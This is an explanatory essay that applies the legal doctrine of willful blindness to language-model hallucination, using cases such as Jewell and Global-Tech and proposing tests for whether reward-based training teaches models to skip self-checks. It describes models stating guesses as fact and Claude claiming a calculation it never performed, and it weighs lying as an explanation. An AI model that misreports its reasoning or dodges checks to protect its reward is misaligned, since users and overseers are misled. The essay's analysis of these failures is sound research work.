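# Can Training Make AI Systems Willfully Blind to Their Own Limitations?

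## What is the question, and what must a reader know first?

In criminal law, willful blindness means suspecting that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Courts in the United States and England treat a person who does this much like one who knew. For example, if a courier doesn't open a suitcase because he suspects it holds drugs, saying that nobody told him what was inside is a weak defense.

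Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a failing that at least resembles willful blindness. They often give a confident wrong answer when "I don't know" or "I can't do this" would have been accurate. Developers train these models by scoring their outputs. If admitting a limitation lowers the score, so will checks that tend to lead to an admission, and training might therefore teach a model to skip or ignore those checks. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether it fits the legal term "willful blindness".

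### One question and five wrong answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times in May 2025, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The field calls plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

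The model could in principle detect that a name is unfamiliar before it produces a date. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default pushes it to reply that it has too little information. A competing "known answer" mechanism switches that default off when the name is well known. The model therefore answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" mechanism, the model quite consistently stated that Batkin plays chess.

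Now take a model that gets the birthday wrong. At least five different things could have gone on beforehand.

The model's computation may have contained nothing that marked the name as unfamiliar, or that could reasonably have been expected to. In a person, this would be an innocent mistake. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an influential model statute from the American Law Institute, a mistake of fact is a defense when it rules out the mental state that the offense requires.

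The system may also have had a clear sign that it lacked the date, and still stated one as fact. The legal counterpart is knowledge, which means that a person is aware his conduct is the kind the law forbids.

The model may instead have had only a weaker sign that any date would be risky, and guessed anyway. That corresponds to recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The risk would have been justifiable if the user had asked for a best guess, but this user asked for a date only if the model knew it.

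Or there was no sign, but there should have been, because a competently built model would have had one. Negligence requires no awareness at all, only a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Anthropic describes a fault that might qualify: a name can be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model has nothing else stored about the person. (It is already hard to say here whether the negligence is the model's or its builder's.)

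Finally, the model may have had enough of a sign to suspect that it did not know, could have checked, and did not check because the result might have obliged it to say that it did not know. This is the willfully blind case, and it is defined mainly by the reason for not checking. A model that skips a check because checking is slow is not being willfully blind. "Suspect" is only shorthand here for something in the model's computation, and whether anything there justifies the word is disputed.

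The legal mental states, from most to least blameworthy, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness, and negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates them with a glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant. One patron throws the glass at a rival fan below, hoping to hit him (purpose). Another drops it on a crowd, almost certain that it will hit someone but not aiming to (knowledge). A third leaves it on the ledge, aware that it may well fall (recklessness), and a fourth leaves it there without realizing that it might (negligence). None of the five wrong birthdays involves purpose, which would require a model that aimed to give a false date.

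Willful blindness is a way of establishing knowledge, so it has no separate level in this ranking. For example, a patron might think there are probably people below, deliberately avoid looking over the edge, and then drop the glass. The *Model Penal Code* comes close to this result by treating awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The US Supreme Court's two-part test also requires deliberate avoidance. Federal statutes don't define any of these terms uniformly, so the ranking is a common point of reference that courts apply in different ways.

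### Why it matters which one happened

All five look the same from the outside because each produces a wrong date, so we can't tell the cause from the answer alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that an incorrect response isn't necessarily a random guess, and that automatic marking sometimes fails a correct answer only because the list of accepted answers omits it.

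The right fix depends on the cause, though. If a model has no sign that it doesn't know something, it needs the missing fact or a better sense of what it doesn't know. Supplying facts is only a partial fix, because there are always more obscure people to cover. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that the rarer a concept is in a model's training text, the more likely the model is to make something up about it. If the model has the sign but answers anyway, making the sign more accurate may change nothing, and developers have to work on how the answer depends on it. If the model guesses recklessly, developers have to change how guesses are rewarded. And if training has taught the model to avoid checking, a more accurate check will go unused until training stops favoring the avoidance.

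Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give a reason to take this question seriously. They tested ten fairly small models on three sets of questions, some of which had no answer or lacked the information needed for one. Just before the first word of each reply, they took the score of the model's strongest candidate for beginning an answer and subtracted the score of its strongest candidate for beginning an admission such as "I don't know". This margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all 30 pairings of model and question set. But on average it favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The researchers call this "a control failure rather than a knowledge failure".

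That verdict is a little hasty when applied to any single wrong answer. Separating two large groups of questions shows that the models generally carry information about answerability, but some of that 27% may still be cases where no sign was present. A small classifier that read the internal parts with the most effect on the margin chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. Some usable information was therefore getting lost on the way to the answer, although part of the gain came from fewer needless refusals rather than fewer false answers.

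### How a model comes to give an answer

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. This stage alone can make a model give wrong birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern and a model can't work out one it hasn't absorbed. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that some errors would occur even if the training text contained none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. These are innocent mistakes, since the argument does not require the model to avoid anything.

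In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good behavior, have it produce answers, and score them. The score is the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. This works even if the model doesn't want the reward or represent it at all. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. Post-training is also the stage most suspected of making models blind to their own limitations. For example, if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores slightly more on average than an honest "I don't know".

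A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes, layer after layer, as it processes a question. Researchers can read them, as Nguyen and colleagues did, or alter them, as Anthropic did in the Batkin experiment. An inability signal is a pattern in the activations that predicts that the model will fail or does not know the answer. Researchers may be able to read such a pattern even if the model does not use it.

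Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. Each word a model writes depends partly on the words before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer, and a model may use it to examine where a remembered date came from. The written reasoning can also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of that calculation inside the model. For an easier problem, which involved the square root of 0.64, they did find the intermediate step.

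A tool call is a request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out, such as a web search or a short program, with the result returned to the model as text. A web search is the obvious way to check an obscure birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none searched the web, and none gave the right title or year. By itself, this is weak evidence of avoidance, because a search counts as a skipped check only if the model could have run one and had some sign that it needed to. A self-check is anything a model could use to determine whether it can do a task or has done it, including internal computation, a line of reasoning or a tool call.

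A model abstains when it declines to answer, or says that it does not know or cannot do the task. How often a model abstains is largely separate from how much it knows. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, sorted replies into correct, hallucinated and abstained. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on almost 59%, entirely because Llama abstained more often. Abstaining more is not always better, as GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions. Newer models also differ in whether they abstain or guess. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centric models, examined the factual questions that each tested model failed to answer correctly. The six Jais models mostly abstained on them, while most of the other open models and two of the three frontier models mostly guessed.

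Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy will be correct. A calibrated model can still state a guess as fact. For example, if someone's birthday was not in its training data, a perfectly calibrated model would give any particular date a chance of about 1 in 365, but it could still answer with one date and no hedge. That would not be an innocent mistake, because the model had assigned the date such a low probability.

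### Not knowing a fact and not being able to do a task

The birthday question tests for a missing fact, but models can also fail when no fact is missing. Kalai and colleagues also asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, again telling them to answer only if they knew. The answer is one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3, and two other systems did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. The models could not carry out the task, which was also the problem in the invented cosine calculation. These models date from spring 2025, but the distinction between lacking a fact and being unable to carry out a task does not depend on them.

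Not knowing a fact and being unable to do a task call for different checks. Ignorance of a fact should show up early, when the model fails to recognize a name, and looking the fact up fixes it. Inability may show only after the model has tried the task, so the natural check is on the result, such as counting the letters one at a time or running the program it just wrote. This gives the model more points at which it could decline to check. An honest admission would also be different: "I can't do this" or "I tried, and it failed" rather than "I don't know". A model might be good at one kind of admission and bad at the other, so evidence about unfamiliar names does not automatically apply to unfinished tasks.

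### What the legal words are for

No court has found an AI model willfully blind, and the cases so far have not looked for a guilty mind in the model. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host stood accused of embezzlement. The court rejected claims that OpenAI had been negligent or had acted with "actual malice", as Eric Goldman's blog recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Actual malice depended on whether OpenAI, rather than ChatGPT, knew that the statements were false or was aware that they were likely to be, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue claims over false statements by the chatbot Bard, and the defendant was again the company, Google (Claims Journal, 2026). A Chinese court did consider the legal status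 of AI itself. It refused to enforce a chatbot's promise to pay a user 100,000 yuan if its information proved wrong, because AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights", as quoted by City News Service.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, defend roughly this position. They oppose attributing criminal intent to an AI system because punishment presupposes something one can meaningfully blame. They also point out that courts infer intent from conduct rather than observing it directly, and impute it to corporations, which have no minds. This makes it reasonable to use the law's categories to sort wrong answers by what came before them, without assuming that a model can be guilty or that it experiences anything.

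The same categories apply much more literally to the people around the model. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may infer culpability when a company deliberately declines to investigate how its system behaves under stress. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) makes a similar argument about firms that choose not to run an available test.

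## When does the law treat avoided knowledge as knowledge?

Willful blindness began as a rule of English criminal law in the 1860s, and American courts soon adopted it. The classic illustration is an innkeeper who believes his guests are gambling in the back room and deliberately stays out. The US Supreme Court traces some of this history in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). In 1882 a federal trial judge told a jury that it was a "great misapprehension" to suppose that a person may close his eyes to every source of information and then offer his ignorance as an excuse. In 1899 the Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a bank officer who purposely avoids finding out whether a customer has the money to cover a check.

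Few people think the innkeeper should get away with it. It is much less clear how strongly he has to suspect, whether staying out of the room is enough, and whether his reason for staying out matters.

### The hidden compartment in *Jewell*

The modern American rule comes largely from *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states.

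In a Tijuana bar, Charles Jewell and a friend met a stranger who called himself Ray. Ray offered to sell them marijuana and, when they declined, offered them $100 to drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell took the job, and at the border the car turned out to hold 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

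According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell admitted thinking that something illegal was probably in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that the people at the border wouldn't find anything either. At trial he said that he had noticed a "void" in the trunk but did not know what it was and did not investigate. Looking into it would have settled the matter, so a person can evidently be willfully blind despite doing a fair amount of checking.

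The statutes punished only people who imported or possessed drugs knowingly. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict even if Jewell was not actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four.

The majority's moral justification was that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable". Its linguistic justification was that people ordinarily claim to know things of which they are less than absolutely certain, so someone who is aware that a fact is highly probable can act "knowingly". The majority also worried that many couriers could truthfully testify that they didn't know what they were carrying, and that if the law accepted this as a defense, drug traffickers "would make the most of it".

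These justifications support different rules. If awareness of a high probability is already knowledge, it shouldn't matter whether Jewell avoided learning the truth. If avoiding the truth makes him as blameworthy as someone who knew, then he did not know, and a court needs some authority for punishing him under a statute that uses the word "knowingly". Much of the later disagreement goes back to this conflict.

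Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. He accepted that the evidence could support a conviction but found three faults in the jury instruction. It did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. It did not tell the jurors to acquit him if he actually believed the car held none. It also let them convict a man who was truly ignorant, even though ignorance, however unreasonable, is not knowledge. Kennedy gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may deliberately take it home without learning what is inside and still be completely innocent.

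The majority replied that Jewell's ignorance could be "solely and entirely" the result of his purpose only if he already had facts that made the marijuana all but certain. This doesn't really answer the example. The child could have opened the package, so his ignorance may also be entirely the result of deciding not to look, and yet he suspects nothing. The majority did concede that the judge should have been more direct about both high probability and contrary belief. It let the conviction stand partly because Jewell's lawyer had not objected on those grounds. (Kennedy thought that the lawyer had come close enough.)

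### A definition without avoidance

Kennedy wanted the jury to hear the definition of knowledge in section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code. Under that definition, a person knows that a fact exists if he is aware of a high probability that it does and doesn't actually believe that it doesn't.

Both halves of the definition concern what this particular defendant thought. It makes no difference that a reasonable person would have been suspicious if he wasn't, and a sincere belief that the car is clean protects even a foolish driver. The Code puts no number on "high". It also applies this definition only to facts that exist when the person acts, as the drafters explained in their commentary. "There are drugs in this car" qualifies, and "this delivery will kill someone" does not. (The same limit would matter if the question were whether someone will manage a task that he has not yet tried.)

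The drafters wrote the section to deal with willful blindness but did not make avoidance part of it, so the Code is broader than the ordinary idea of willful blindness in one respect and narrower in another. A courier who takes the car apart, finds nothing, and still thinks it very likely that there are drugs in it has avoided nothing, yet the Code treats him as knowing. The Code also lets off a buyer who has reason to think that goods may be stolen, forms no belief either way, and deliberately avoids finding out. Rollin Perkins, a criminal law scholar whom both sides cited in *Jewell*, criticized the Code for this.

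### What counts as avoiding?

Not asking can look very similar to taking care not to find out. The Seventh Circuit tried to distinguish the two in *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990). Nicholas Janis, himself a gambler, rented out a house that a gambling ring used to take bets over the telephone. A bookmaker he knew had arranged the rental, and an aide to the head of the ring often paid the rent. Prosecutors charged Janis with aiding the ring, a charge that required proof that he knew what the house was for.

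The trial judge gave what American lawyers call an "ostrich instruction", which allowed the jurors to find that Janis knew something if he had strongly suspected it and had "shut his eyes for fear that he would learn". The government pointed out that Janis commuted along a main road near the house and could easily have turned off to look. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, answered that this showed only a lack of curiosity. It would have been different if the house had stood on the main road and Janis had changed his route for fear of what he would see. Ostriches "are not merely careless birds", Posner wrote; in popular belief, they bury their heads. The court gave Janis a new trial because there was no evidence that he had deliberately avoided finding out, and the instruction had only confused the jury's real task of deciding whether he knew.

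Posner thought that a person could avoid knowledge through a physical act or a mental one. In an earlier case, a drug dealer had sometimes pretended to be fussing under the hood of his car during a delivery, which was clearly enough. Mental avoidance was "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". Including it makes Posner's line hard to apply, because a landlord who suppresses his curiosity and one who never had any will both drive past the turning. A jury needs other evidence to tell them apart.

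Other judges have required less. In an unpublished ruling that sets no precedent, the Ninth Circuit (2016) considered the case of a man whom strangers had offered $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight and, according to a witness, people in the van talked audibly about unloading marijuana. The court held that a jury could reasonably treat his failure to inquire as deliberate ignorance, though he had done nothing comparable to changing one's route to work. The court seems willing to let jurors infer that a person deliberately avoided asking questions when the truth was almost obvious.

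### Does the reason for not looking matter?

Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson when Border Patrol agents stopped it and found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets. She had noticed a detergent smell before setting off, and had not believed her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. Her mother, who was in the car, was visibly nervous and had a lot of cash despite being out of work, and Heredia admitted that this made her suspect drugs. But she said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over and look.

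Before *United States v. Heredia* (2007), some Ninth Circuit rulings had required prosecutors to show that a defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense later. Heredia argued that the jury should have had to consider this motive, since her own reason for not looking was safety. Ten of the fifteen Ninth Circuit judges who heard the case rejected her argument and dropped the requirement, keeping only suspicion and deliberate avoidance. They reasoned that the word "deliberate" already protects people who can't safely or practically check, because a choice forced by circumstances is not deliberate. Otherwise, they held, a person's reason for not looking has no bearing on whether she had enough information to count as knowing.

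The majority left some role for motive. It suggested that the trial judge could have told the jurors to find no deliberate avoidance if safety concerns had motivated Heredia's failure to investigate. The ruling probably makes most sense as requiring that a check was reasonably available, regardless of why the person didn't make it. On that reading, the facts were against Heredia. The key she had would not open the trunk, but she could have asked her mother or her aunt whether there were drugs in the car.

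Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed that the conviction should stand, but he thought that a motive to escape criminal responsibility was essential. He imagined a man who strongly suspects that his mother's suitcase contains marijuana, but carries it for her and deliberately doesn't look inside. The man isn't trying to escape criminal responsibility. Kleinfeld also raised the case of FedEx, which must realize that some of its packages contain drugs but doesn't inspect them, to save time and money. The majority replied that when only a tiny percentage of packages contain drugs, there isn't a high probability that any particular one does. That is a good answer about FedEx, but the majority had no comparable answer about the son.

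Kleinfeld's position is close to that of Glanville Williams, the English scholar whose textbook the courts quoted in both *Jewell* and *Global-Tech*. Williams limited willful blindness to someone who suspected the fact, realized it was probable, and refrained from confirming it because he "wanted in the event to be able to deny knowledge". He warned that without that condition, nothing would separate the rule from negligence. Williams was less demanding about avoidance, since he thought deliberately failing to inquire was enough. Some English writers have disagreed with him about the boundary between willful blindness and recklessness. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a commentary from the standpoint of English law, names *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading English authority.

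The choice between these views changes the result in ordinary cases. Someone who skips a check only because it is slow falls outside Williams's rule, but may fall within *Heredia*'s if their suspicion was strong enough. By analogy, the same might be true of a model.

### The deep fryer and the two-part test

The Supreme Court took up the doctrine in a dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had agreed to supply fryers for the American market. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer carried no US patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could legally sell its version, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and reported that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

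SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing retailers to infringe its patent. A lower court had found enough evidence that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" of a patent. The Supreme Court held that this standard was too weak where the law requires knowledge. Instead, the defendant must personally believe the fact is highly probable and take "deliberate actions" to avoid learning of it.

The Court chose these requirements to distinguish willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. Pentalpha would have been merely reckless if it had sold the fryers despite a known and unjustified risk that their design was patented, and negligent if it had missed a risk it should have noticed. A willfully blind company acts to avoid confirming something it already thinks highly probable, so it "can almost" be said to have known.

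Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many US patents himself and was well aware that products for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court could think of no motive for keeping the lawyer in the dark other than to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". Motive served here as evidence that the avoidance was deliberate, and the Court did not make it a separate requirement. (It also treated Sham's state of mind as Pentalpha's, which is harder to do when no one person at a company has all the facts.)

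Pentalpha paid for a check but withheld the information that would have made it useful. So to find willful blindness, one has to ask both whether somebody ran a check and whether it had a fair chance of revealing the unwelcome answer.

The Court said the federal appeals courts already agreed on its test, which slightly overstated their agreement. Its own footnote cites one ruling that accepted "active indifference to the truth" and another that accepted an intentional failure to investigate, both of which are easier to prove than "deliberate actions". Although *Global-Tech* was a civil case, several appeals courts have since used its definition in criminal cases. The wording still varies. *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for criminal juries, uses the phrase "deliberately avoided learning the truth" and includes an explicit exception for a defendant who actually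 believed the opposite.

The two-part test has no such exception. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court and the only dissenter in the case, objected to this. He wrote that a person can believe there is a high probability of infringement and still conclude that there is none. How often this happens depends on what "high" means. Few people who think a fact is 90% likely to be true sincerely believe it is false, but many who think it is 40% likely would, and a jury might call 40% high if the stakes were serious.

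### Is it knowledge, a substitute for knowledge, or recklessness?

Judge Susan Graber, who dissented in *Heredia*, thought that most people covered by the doctrine already know the fact they avoid confirming. Her example was a wife whose husband comes home at one in the morning every Friday, never reveals where he has been, won't meet her eye, and leaves shirts with lipstick stains in the hamper. The wife's friends will agree that she "knows" about the affair even if she refuses to seek confirmation. Graber concluded that sensible jurors can convict a drug courier on the same kind of evidence, and that a special instruction about deliberate ignorance is wrong and unnecessary. Kennedy similarly argued in *Global-Tech* that attempts to avoid confirming a fact may be good evidence that the person already knew it.

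This is persuasive about the husband but less so about weaker suspicions. Kleinfeld pointed out that if Heredia had been a witness at her aunt's trial, the court would not have let her testify that there was marijuana in the car, because she lacked personal knowledge of it. Yet she could be imprisoned for knowing the same thing. The problem in *Jewell* also remains, because if high probability is enough for knowledge, the avoidance requirement is unnecessary. *Global-Tech* does require avoidance, so its test fits better with the idea that willful blindness substitutes for knowledge.

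Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, openly accepts that idea. He says courts "pretend" that ignorant defendants had the knowledge a statute requires, and he wants to find a principled reason for the pretense. The usual reason is the "equal culpability thesis", the claim that acting in willful ignorance is as bad as acting with knowledge. According to Sarch, courts often invoke this thesis but rarely examine it.

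One objection is that the thesis, even if true, would not justify convicting someone under a law that requires knowledge. Robbins (1990), in *The Ostrich Instruction*, argues that judges who accept a lesser mental state where a statute requires knowledge take over the legislature's job of defining crimes. He recognizes that the guilty could otherwise use ignorance as a loophole, but still rejects the Model Penal Code's definition as a solution. Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, connect the dispute to the principle of legality, which forbids punishment without a law. Two acts can be equally bad even when only one is a crime, so showing that Jewell was as bad as a knowing smuggler does not by itself show that he broke a law against knowing smuggling.

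Graber made this objection more specific. Congress had written "having reasonable cause to believe" into neighboring drug provisions but not into the one that applied to Heredia, so it knew how to cover people who fall short of knowledge. The majority replied that such phrases set a much lower standard, which a person can meet whatever she actually believes, and so are little evidence of how far "knowingly" extends. It added that Congress had not overridden *Jewell* in three decades. Graber answered that Congress's inaction could have several explanations, which seems right. The courts' strongest argument is still the practical one from *Jewell*, that couriers would otherwise make sure not to know what they were carrying.

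The other objection is that the thesis is false, at least as a general claim. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how criminal defense lawyers avoid facts they don't want. They rarely ask a client whether he did it. They ask what evidence the police have, frame their questions narrowly, and cut him off if he seems too eager to confess. They do this to preserve deniability, the motive that Williams and Kleinfeld thought made willful blindness culpable. But many people would hesitate to say that these lawyers are as bad as lawyers who knowingly present perjury. Kennedy used nearly the same comparison in *Global-Tech* and thought the answer "not obvious".

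In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, Hellman (2009) argues that a lawyer or doctor can be justified in cultivating ignorance about whether a client or patient is truthful. She argues that neither Husak and Callender's account of willful blindness, which depends on motive, nor an account based on recklessness can distinguish these professionals from drug couriers. She proposes instead that blindness is culpable when the decision to remain blind is unjustified.

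In an earlier article, *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), Sarch rejects both the broad thesis that many courts have adopted and the narrower versions from Husak, Luban and Hellman. He starts from a duty to investigate reasonably. As Webster restates the resulting view in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, a willfully ignorant person is, other things being equal, as culpable as a knowing one if she is culpable enough for failing in her duty to inform herself. This view handles the examples fairly well. Jewell had strong reason to look in the compartment, and looking would have taken little effort. The man with his mother's suitcase had a much weaker duty to search it, if he had one at all.

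Kleinfeld and Graber both objected that the *Heredia* majority had invented a duty to investigate that appears nowhere in the statute, and they could object to Sarch's duty on the same ground. One could reply that Sarch uses the duty to narrow an existing rule. Under Sarch's proposal, nobody would go to prison merely for failing to investigate, and some people who now count as knowing under *Heredia* would go free.

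Simons (2022) writes that willful blindness, in the Model Penal Code's terms, requires recklessness plus a culpable motive, but not knowledge. This formula has considerable merit, because anyone who goes ahead without justification, thinking it highly probable that there are drugs in the car, is already reckless. The dispute is then about what else the law must require before it may punish that person as if he knew. *Heredia* and the Code's own definition both fit the formula badly. The *Heredia* majority accepted deliberate avoidance for almost any reason, and the Code's definition requires neither avoidance nor a motive.

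### What each test requires

The table separates five elements that judges often conflate in their opinions. "Implicit" means that a test does not state the element but makes little sense without it.

| Test | Suspicion | Available check | Act of avoidance | Motive | No sincere contrary belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's account of the English rule | Suspects the fact and realizes that it is probable | Implicit | Yes, but deliberately not inquiring is enough | Yes: wants to be able to deny knowledge | Not stated |
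| Instruction in *Jewell* | Implicit, according to the majority | Implicit | Yes: a conscious purpose to avoid the truth | No further reason required | Implicit, according to the majority |
| Model Penal Code 2.02(7) | Aware of a high probability | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Giovannetti* | Knows or strongly suspects | Implicit | Yes: a physical or mental effort; lack of curiosity is not enough | Fear of learning the truth, in the instruction's wording | Not stated |
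| *Heredia*, majority | Aware of a high probability | Yes, in effect | Yes: deliberate avoidance | No | Yes, in the instruction given |
| *Heredia*, Kleinfeld | Believes that the drugs are present | Implicit | Yes: avoids confirmation | Yes: wants to be able to deny knowledge | Yes |
| *Global-Tech* | Believes that there is a high probability | Implicit | Yes: deliberate actions | No, but it can serve as evidence | Not stated |

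## What would willful blindness be in a system that may have no will?

Jurors must infer what a courier suspected he was carrying, and why he didn't check, from what he said and did on one occasion. A model is easier to study in some respects, because researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one circumstance, and record its activations. They can therefore turn what courts look for in a person into experimental tests without first settling whether the model has a will.

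### Five criteria

A model would be willfully blind to one of its limitations if all of the following were true:

1. An inability signal is present before the model commits to an answer.
2. A cheap and reliable self-check is available.
3. The model skips the self-check, or runs it but the result never reaches the answer.
4. It does this more when the result would cost reward.
5. Training produced that pattern.

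The first three correspond to suspicion, an available check and avoidance. The fourth does the work of motive, which some judges require and the *Heredia* majority did not. It seems necessary here even if *Heredia* was right about people. We normally assume that a driver who doesn't look in her trunk could have chosen to, whereas a model's failure to check may be no more of a choice than a calculator's. If the failure becomes more common as the result becomes less welcome, that is at least evidence of something beyond an omission. (A deployed model usually receives no reward at all, so "would cost reward" means that the result would lead to the kind of output that lowered the score in training.)

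In the birthday example, repeated recall is a better test of avoidance than a web search, which might supply the date and so earn the reward. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times, it gave three different dates. A model that reasons before it answers could try to recall the date several times within one reply and compare the results. This takes little compute, and disagreement is strong evidence of guessing, but it doesn't reveal the right date. The check's main effect would be to oblige the model to say that it doesn't know.

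Suppose researchers give such a model a list of obscure people and vary how they score its replies. A right date always earns a point. Under the first rule, a wrong date loses a point and "I don't know" scores zero, so the check helps the model's score. Under the second, both score zero, so the check hardly matters. Under the third, a wrong date scores zero and "I don't know" loses a point, so the check is likely to lower the score. Suppose the model runs the check, comparing its recollections, for 80% of the names under the first rule, 30% under the second and 5% under the third. The drop from 80% to 30% may be indifference, like that of the landlord in *Giovannetti* who never turned off the main road to look at his house. The drop from 30% to 5% looks like avoidance, because the check takes the same effort and only the consequences of its result are worse.

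To test the fifth criterion, the researchers would compare the model with its version from before post-training and with copies trained under the other rules. The text that models learn from often shows people avoiding bad news, so a model might have picked up the habit by imitation in pretraining. A user's instruction not to double-check could also cause the same behavior.

The same criteria separate willful blindness from other explanations of a wrong birthday.

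| Explanation | What happens in the model | Criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ignorance | Nothing in the activations marks the name as unfamiliar | 1 |
| Poor calibration | The activations indicate 90% confidence in dates that are right 10% of the time | 1, because the signal predicts success |
| Lying | The model has registered that it lacks the date, and uses this in giving a false one | 3 |
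| Reckless guessing | The signal marks any date as doubtful, and the model guesses, but what a check would cost has no effect on whether it checks | 4 |
| Saving effort | The model skips slow checks, whatever they would reveal | 4 |

Lying is the hardest of these to distinguish from blindness, because a liar's answer also doesn't show what the check revealed. But the result of the check can still affect what a lying model does elsewhere. The model might choose a date that nobody can disprove, or decline to bet on the date it has just given. In a blind model, the result would have no such effects. The loss of usable information that Nguyen and colleagues found is consistent with lying, blindness, or an ordinary defect.

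### When training makes a model sure

The Model Penal Code's exception for sincere contrary belief matters a lot for models, because training might change the confidence itself.

For example, suppose a model starts out 5% confident in its answers about obscure birthdays and is right 5% of the time. After post-training, it is 90% confident but still right 5% of the time. If the new confidence governs everything the model does, no inability signal remains, so the model fails the first criterion and is sincerely wrong. But the confidence might exist only in the wording of its answers. Researchers could test for this by letting the model stake points on a date or pass the question to another system. A model that writes "certainly" and then declines the bet has a weak claim to the exception.

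Under the exception, training that leaves the signal intact but teaches the model to avoid checks could make it willfully blind, while training that destroys the signal would make it innocent. This is awkward because the second model is worse at recognizing its limits. Similarly, a courier who gradually talks himself into believing that the suitcases hold books is safer under the Code than one who still has doubts. I would call the model that lost the signal blinded rather than willfully blind. Its training history helps explain its overconfidence, but it no longer has the suspicion that willful blindness requires.

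### The objection that models have no intentions

So far "avoidance" has meant a pattern in a machine's behavior, and many lawyers would say that this leaves out the essential part, the state of mind behind it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that current AI programs "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They argue that if liability depended on intention, the use of AI might escape it altogether. They propose that the law either ascribe intentions to the program, by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or apply an objective standard such as reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies that build and use the program are responsible.

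Part of their argument is that the best reason for courts to consider a defendant's actual state of mind is to protect liberty. Someone who could go to prison for an innocent remark may stop making valuable ones, so the Supreme Court requires prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker understood the effect of his words. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit will not silence it.

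Ayres and Balkin apply this to a model that invents crimes when asked what crimes a person has committed. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with actual malice. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to investigate before they publish and language models "do not work this way". They would treat the model as a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care with training data, filters and testing.

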